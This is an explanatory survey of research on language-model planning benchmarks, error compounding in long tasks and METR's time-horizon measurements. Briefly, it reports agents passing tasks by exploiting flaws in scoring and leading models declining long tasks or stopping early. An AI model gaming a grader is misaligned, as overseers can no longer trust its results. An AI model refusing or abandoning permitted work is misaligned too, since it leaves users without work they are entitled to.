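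*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of planning tests. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes early results in which neither GPT-3 nor BLOOM, another large model, solved any problem with five blocks. In a preliminary trial, people solved 78% of the planning problems.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested newer models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, of which GPT-4 solved 210. The paper also tested them on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same problems by replacing the names with unrelated words. The change makes no difference to a classical planner, but a model that relies on having read about stacking blocks should do much worse. GPT-4 solved only one disguised problem. It still solved only about 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the words back, so unfamiliar vocabulary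 was not the whole difficulty.

The group tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a week after its release. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary problems and 317 of the disguised ones. In a new version that used random strings as names, it solved 224, where earlier models had solved none. But it solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible, it recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54. It also cost $42 per 100 problems. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

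Valmeekam and colleagues classed o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and kept their claim about ordinary language models. These new models were still well behind classical planners in early 2025. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 problems from older planning competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63%, while the planner Fast Downward solved all but two.

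### Newer models against the best planners

Corrêa and colleagues set much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. To reduce the risk of contamination, they generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The program VAL checked every plan.

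The researchers compared the models with three classical planners, which had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. In a second round, the researchers used the same tasks but replaced all names with random strings. They added the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a 2026 revision.

| System | Tasks solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Tasks solved with random strings (of 360) |
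|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

This is what we would expect from a shortfall, and it is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that language models cannot plan. The narrower claim, that models cannot plan if they answer without reasoning first, has held up better. GPT-4.1, which answers this way, failed on every disguised task. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement mainly to its training for problems that require reasoning.

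The lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to mean much, because each model had only one attempt at each task. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random strings but only 35 with ordinary names, which probably reflects chance. It is safer to say that the best model drew level with the best planner. Their strengths also differed by domain:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Did Gemini recognise the disguised domain? |
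|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
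| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |

Models did especially well where the same few actions repeat, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Blocksworld, Gemini's usual strategy was to put every block on the table and then build the towers from scratch. This is sensible and works for any number of blocks, but it requires little search, so a very long valid plan isn't evidence that a model compared many alternatives. Some failures may also come from execution rather than planning, since a model can have the right strategy and still make a mistake while writing out hundreds of steps. The same possibility matters in a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

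The last column matters because the disguise only works if the model cannot recognise the original domain. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently identified four of the domains from their structure, such as Sokoban from rules about pushing things around a grid. It could then have used anything it had learned about those domains in training. If such knowledge explained its success, its score should have fallen sharply in the four domains it never identified. Its score there fell by only seven tasks, from 141 to 134, the same loss as in the domains it recognised, where it fell from 104 to 97.

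This mostly answers the worry about recognition. A sceptic could still reply that a model might draw on knowledge of a domain without naming it, and that all eight domains were public before these models were trained. Domains invented after training ends would make a better test.

Familiar names still help. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Models that can't write as much lose more accuracy when the names are disguised. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld problems for a model that could write only 2,048 tokens. Its share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them changed.

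Corrêa and colleagues point out several limits of their result. A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically solves a task within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. The models' plans are also not guaranteed to be valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and users without a checking program would not know which plans to trust. A valid plan of any length counted as a success. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

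Having a model write a planning program can avoid the first two problems. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote one Python program per domain. At each step the program could choose only from actions whose preconditions held, so every plan it returned was valid. These programs solved more competition problems than standard planners within the same time and memory limits. The program did the planning, but the model had to understand the domain well enough to write it.

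### Planning errors in agent tasks

Agents seldom receive a complete list of the available actions and their effects, so they have to work out what a website or command line allows while they use it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined how agents fail in such settings as tasks get longer. Their test suite, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms. They began with short tasks that an agent could do, then lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several together.

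The team collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed. Success dropped sharply in every setting once tasks passed a certain length. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 93% of the shortest tasks and 7% of the longest. A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven types of failure. On a sample of 40, its labels closely matched a human expert's (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two experts agreed less well with each other (κ = 0.61), so the types are somewhat hard to tell apart.

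Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgetting dominate failures as tasks lengthen, and that bigger models alone are unlikely to fix this. Planning errors were the most common type, at 65% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 47% for Claude. But forgetting, which they define as ignoring an instruction that is still in the context window, accounted for at most 2.5% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 4.4% for Claude. Losing information that no longer fitted in memory accounted for 18% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 2% for Claude. Claude more often had trouble with its environment, for example by not noticing that a command had failed (33%). These totals combine short and long tasks, so they cannot show whether the mix of failures changes with task length.

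"Planning error" is also a broad label here. In one example, a robot arm reached for a second cube while still holding the first, violating the kind of precondition that PDDL tests check. In another, an agent received a question with several parts and wrote a database query for only one of them. That looks more like incomplete reading than a failure to order actions. The two models date from 2025, and GPT-5-mini is a small one, so the study provides little evidence about what limits the best agents now.

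### Whether success on puzzles carries over

A PDDL domain file removes much of the difficulty of ordinary planning. It gives the model written rules for the effects of every action, and LeCun thinks current agents cannot predict those effects for themselves. Long valid plans show that a model can apply such rules hundreds of times in a row, but not that it can discover them. The file also fixes the level of detail, so none of the eight domains tests whether a planner can decide for itself which smaller tasks to consider, as Bouchard's example of making a sandwich requires.

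Researchers have tested newer models on tasks closer to acting in the world. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five visual games played one move at a time, such as rotating pipes until they connect or untangling ropes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the best planners on PDDL tasks, won 4% of the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. People scored at least 83% on every task in an earlier version of the test.

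Gemini's result shows that success on written puzzles doesn't always carry over to visual ones. It doesn't show that planning is at fault, because a model that misreads the picture will choose bad moves however well it plans. The improvement across the OpenAI models again suggests a shortfall, although better vision may explain part of the gain. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that plan tasks on mobile phones, doesn't measure planning separately either. GPT-6 Astra came first of 14 models with 77%, but the score combines tool use, memory, skills and delegation to other agents.

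*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the problems the same and changing only how models had to solve them. It described 50 tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. In one condition, models wrote the whole plan before acting. In the other, they acted step by step and could inspect the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt.

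The best result fell from 78% of solvable tasks when models planned to 40% when they acted. Acting should have been at least as easy, because an agent can always write the full plan first and then carry it out. Agents checked the state before only 7% of their actions. The models did not make good use of whatever planning ability they had when they had to act. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, were older ones that do not reason before answering, so current agents may behave differently.

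To find out, researchers could repeat this experiment with current reasoning models, in domains invented after their training ended. Each model would face the same problems under four conditions:

- It receives the PDDL files and writes a full plan.
- It receives an ordinary description and writes a full plan.
- It receives the description and acts step by step.
- It acts step by step without knowing the effects of its actions, and has to discover them.

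The same hidden rules would check every action. If scores stayed level across all four conditions, planning ability would have carried over, at least to tasks whose rules can be written down. If scores fell, researchers could give the agent a correct plan and see whether it then succeeded. If it still failed, the problem would be perception or execution rather than planning. LeCun's argument implies that scores will fall most in the last condition and that the fall will persist in later language models. Khoja's implies that the fall will shrink with each generation.

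## Whether small errors make long tasks impossible

A model with a correct plan can still make mistakes while carrying it out, and each extra step adds another chance of one. In 2023 LeCun argued that language models therefore cannot do long tasks correctly. His arithmetic is right, but it describes a system that never corrects a mistake. Models that reason before they answer have since carried out thousands of simple steps in a row, and one specially built system has carried out over a million. Researchers know much less about long tasks whose steps are hard to check.

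### LeCun's argument

At a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that a model builds on its own earlier output. He supposed that each token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his formula for the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct:

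*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The same reasoning applies to any task made up of steps. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability *p* (its step accuracy), it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *p*ⁿ. At a step accuracy of 99%, this is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun granted that training could reduce the error probability *e*, but thought that only a different kind of model could remove the problem.

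He also expected one mistake to lead to others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this worry to research on earlier neural networks. In training, a model predicts the next word of texts that people wrote, so it always has a correct text to continue. In use, it continues its own output, including any mistakes, and its training may not have prepared it for that. Researchers named this mismatch exposure bias.

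The formula depends on three assumptions:

- Errors are independent, so a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another.
- The error rate is constant from the first step to the last.
- The model never corrects itself, so a single mistake ruins the result.

The third assumption matters most. People also make mistakes in long work, and they finish by going back and fixing them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model can do this too. It can write down a wrong answer while working on a problem and then revise it, so the chance of a wrong final answer can go down as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the assumptions as an empirical question about each system.

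Partial correction only slows the decline. Suppose a model has a step accuracy of 99% but repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Its effective step accuracy is then 99.9%. The chance of success still falls exponentially, as LeCun argues, but it takes about ten times as many steps to fall as far. The practical question would then be how long a task has to be before the decline matters.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the argument only concerns whether a model can carry out a plan. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* calculates that a 1% error rate per token gives an 86% chance of at least one wrong token within 200. It adds that this result doesn't show whether the model could form a good plan.

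### Why the same formula can support optimism

The horizon length *H* is the number of steps a model can carry out before its chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level *s*. It follows from the formula by setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For an even chance of success, *s* is 0.5. A step accuracy of 0.99 then gives −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance of a flawless run | Steps at a 90% chance | Steps at a 99% chance |
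|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. For horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, a model needs step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. This is one possible explanation of why agents can take on much longer tasks even when scores on short tests seem to level off.

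The formula doesn't prove the optimists right either, because it can't show that step accuracy will keep improving. The last column of the table also supports LeCun's argument. A model with an even chance of completing 693 steps can be trusted with only 10 if its user wants to be 99% sure of the result.

### An experiment with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution separately from planning and knowledge, so they gave the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of these words as the plan, looks up their numbers and reports the running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57.

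The researchers first gave models with 4 to 32 billion weights one word per turn and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns before making mistakes, even compared with smaller models that were almost perfect on a single step.

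Accuracy on individual turns fell as a run went on, whereas LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate. This could have happened because models handle long contexts badly, or because earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Any loss of accuracy after an error-free history must come from the length of the context, and any further loss when the history contains errors must come from those errors.

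Both effects appeared. After an error-free history, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, while models with over 200 billion weights stayed nearly perfect. But all the models, including the largest, made more mistakes as the researchers planted more errors in the history, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. These experiments therefore support LeCun's idea that models drift after a mistake, at least for models that answer directly.

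Reasoning models did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because training that rewards correct answers makes models less likely to continue in the same manner, or because the models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ignoring earlier answers would protect them in this task, but an agent editing a program has to build on its earlier work, whether or not that work is right.

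Telling models to check their previous answers did not reliably fix the problem. The checks filled up the context window, and the models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting old turns from the context worked better, but it is only possible when later steps don't depend on them.

In a final experiment, models received a whole list of words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Models that had to answer directly, including some of the largest, managed at most about six words. Reasoning models handled much longer lists. The last column below shows the error rate that would produce each result if errors were independent and uncorrected.

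| Reasoning model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

These figures are rough, because each model had only 20 to 50 attempts at each length. A model can also add the numbers in any order, so a sum is not a true chain of steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel, and again found that reasoning helped a lot.

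The running sum is much simpler than real work. To see whether self-conditioning also affects agents, the researchers read records of failed runs on three agent tests. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test. One online shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it failed.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

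A few months earlier, a team at Apple had interpreted similar failures as a limit on reasoning itself. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
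- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the block-stacking puzzle that planning researchers also use.

Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

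Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, so some failures were on impossible puzzles. Output limits also restrict answers to the Tower of Hanoi. At about 10 tokens per move, a model with 64,000 tokens can list the moves for roughly 12 disks, and some models cut their lists short with a remark that the full answer would be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models correctly solved a tower of 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves.

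The point about impossible puzzles is clearly right, but the other two are weaker. Lawsen concedes that the models collapsed well before they reached their output limits. The program is also a textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, not that it can follow it for thousands of moves. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They reported that on a tower of eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40, long before any output limit could matter.

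Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to settle the dispute by testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that output length would not be a problem, but the model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about eight disks or more. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can need 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a far shorter puzzle that leaves very few safe choices. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

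These results don't fit the simple formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk, the number of disks would not affect when the first mistake comes. Randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause of the mistakes. When Shojaee and colleagues removed it from DeepSeek-R1, the model's accuracy on eight disks fell from 18% to zero.

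Sinha and colleagues regard the collapse as a failure of execution, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. This explanation is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi, especially as giving the models the algorithm made no difference, but it is less convincing for River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves of an 11-move solution. The limit has since risen. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, newer reasoning models wrote valid plans hundreds of steps long.

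### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took on a tower of 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers. It made a mistake on something like one move in a thousand, so a run without correction would have contained about a thousand wrong moves. Their system got every move right. It works in three stages:

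1. The system makes a separate call to the model for each move. The call contains the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position. It never sees the rest of the history, so old mistakes cannot influence it.
2. The system throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. Answers beyond about that length were wrong roughly 10% of the time.
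3. The system repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three.

Voting is powerful because several copies of the model have to make the same mistake before a wrong move can win. In the worst case, every wrong answer is the same wrong answer. If the correct one has probability *p*, it then wins the vote with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

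The table works this out for a step accuracy of 99.9%.

| Lead required | Chance that a wrong move wins | Expected wrong moves in the whole run | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 1 | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer runs would need little more computation per step. But the task must be split into small pieces. If each call had to produce several moves, the computation needed would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because whole sequences would rarely match.

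The calculation assumes that errors are nearly independent, as LeCun's argument also does. Independent errors make a long run fail if nobody corrects them, but they are also easy to correct, because two copies of the model seldom fail in the same place. In a trial, GPT-4.1 mini attempted 10,000 moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had consistently preferred a wrong move there, more votes would not have corrected the error.

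The method also requires someone to know in advance how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, decided what counted as a step, and could describe everything the next model call needed in a few numbers. Each step had one correct answer under that strategy, so a program could count identical votes. Drafting a contract has none of these features. Two good versions of a clause will rarely match word for word, and a definition on page 2 can change the meaning of a clause on page 40.

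Meyerson and colleagues accept that it may not be possible to divide some important problems in this way. In early trials, the model itself decided how to break up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results, but multiplication also has exact answers. A sceptic could add that the surrounding program, rather than the model, corrected the errors, though companies can build such programs around their models.

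### How current models fail on long tasks

Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, tested newer models without any such help. Each model had to process a long list of records and write one output for each, for example by adding up numbers, sorting short lists of codes, looking up words or rearranging a table. The longest documents had about 128,000 tokens, split almost equally between input and output. The researchers switched reasoning off and used only models with public weights.

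Across seven models, the share of correct records was 62.8% lower in documents of 128,000 tokens than in documents of 4,000. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, dropped from 91% correct to 55%. At 128,000 tokens, it completed 41 of 240 documents without a mistake, the next best model completed 11, and four models completed none.

The mistakes were very unevenly spread. If DeepSeek had a 55% chance of getting each record right, independent of the others, it would almost never complete a document with hundreds of records, yet it completed 17% of them. One reason is that the tasks differed in difficulty. At this length, DeepSeek got 96% of the arithmetic right but only 26% of the table cells. Models also lost their place in the document, and in the sorting task they often wrote a correctly sorted list of the wrong codes. Without numbered records, average accuracy on sorting and word lookup was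 about two-thirds lower. The scoring exaggerates this effect, because one skipped line shifts every later answer and makes them all count as wrong.

These results probably understate what the best systems can do. Sinha and colleagues found models weakest with reasoning switched off, and Willette and colleagues left out the leading commercial models. In trials, those models often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. An agent that stops early also fails to complete a long task, but not because of accumulated errors.

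Tests of agents show other departures from the formula. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers and found no general theory that predicts how performance declines over long tasks. They call independent compounding "a useful null model", a baseline for comparison. Some coding agents show measurable signs of trouble before they fail, so the risk at each step depends on what has already happened. In a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and the models rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the context window filling up.

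When failures cluster in certain runs, the average error rate is a poor guide to long tasks. Suppose that half of a model's runs never go wrong and the other half have a 2% error rate at each step. The average step accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts that almost no run of 1,000 steps will be flawless, but about half will be. This is better than LeCun's argument implies, but it is still a problem for a user who can't tell in advance which kind of run they have started.

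### Results that would revive or retire the argument

Miranda suggests checking whether a statistical model that allows recovery from errors fits the data better than the simple formula *p*ⁿ. Researchers could measure step accuracy, *p*, on short tasks, use the formula to predict success on tasks 10 and 100 times as long, and then run the long tasks. A higher success rate than predicted would mean that the AI model corrects its mistakes or that its failures cluster in certain runs. A lower rate would point to self-conditioning or trouble with long contexts.

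A second experiment would separate error repair from error clustering. Researchers could plant errors in work that an agent has to build on, such as a faulty function in a half-finished program, and count how many it finds and fixes without a hint. This would also show whether reasoning models still avoid self-conditioning when they cannot ignore their earlier work.

The argument that small errors make long tasks impossible would become plausible again if current reasoning models failed to correct most planted errors and newer ones did no better. Models could then complete longer tasks only by making fewer mistakes, so progress would stop if the error rate stopped falling. The argument would have almost no force if models corrected almost every planted error and their success rate levelled off above zero as tasks grew longer.

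Whether small errors make a long task impossible may depend on how easily they can be noticed. The proof language Lean rejects any invalid step, however long the proof, so errors in the logic can't accumulate unnoticed. An agent that misjudges what customers want may not find out until a lot of later work depends on the mistake.

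## How long a task AI agents can complete

The nonprofit METR measures a task by how long it takes a human expert, because nobody can count the steps needed to debug a program in advance, as they can the moves in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. By this measure, the tasks that the best models can complete grew from about four minutes in early 2023 to about a working week in November 2026. Most of these tasks are self-contained software work, and METR has timed people on very few of the long ones.

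### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They focused on length because, according to METR's post of the same title (2025), agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but often failed to string many together.

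METR first pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to check that the task works.

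An agent then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for passes that the agent got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, to the agent's results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the agent's predicted chance of success is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)ᵏ)

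where *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H* the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 80%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two values imply that *k* is about 0.8.

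### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do half of everything a professional does in two hours, because the people METR times are new to each task. METR therefore recommends comparing the agent with a new hire or a freelancer.

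METR does not count a short task repeated many times as a long task. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. By this rule, the long lists of records in the tests by Willette and colleagues would mostly count as many short tasks.

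### The record up to November 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and repaired or dropped faulty ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the old and new estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | Confidence interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
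| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, mostly because the tasks had changed. The estimated doubling time of the horizon also fell, from 165 days to 131, for models released since 2023, but it stayed at 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

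The new tasks soon proved too easy as well. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR finds a horizon by looking for the task length at which an agent starts to fail, and few of its tasks were long enough to make Opus 4.6 fail. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

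Other evidence suggested that agents could already do much longer tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's Ajeya Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler from very clear specifications, though imperfectly. Either would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to keep up with them.

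METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It measured newer models on a changed set of tasks. The added tasks include some far longer than those in the original collection (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026) and a few that call for judgment, on which models did worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

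A doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, had found the same rate, and put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. Growth had not slowed by November.

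### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional 50% horizon of length, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life:

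*P*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

This is the formula *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. It leaves no freedom in the 80% horizon, which has to be

*H* × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32*H*

For GPT-5, with *H* at 137 minutes, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, while METR's figure was 25 minutes. The table compares the model with the curve implied by METR's two horizons.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success at a constant failure rate | Predicted success on METR's curve |
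|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 44 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

On METR's curve, GPT-5 does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. Something other than length must affect which tasks it fails.

Repeated attempts show more directly that some tasks near GPT-5's horizon were easy for it and others were beyond it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found the split that Wiblin mentions: GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have given the same result only about 3% of the time, so nearly every task would have had mixed results.

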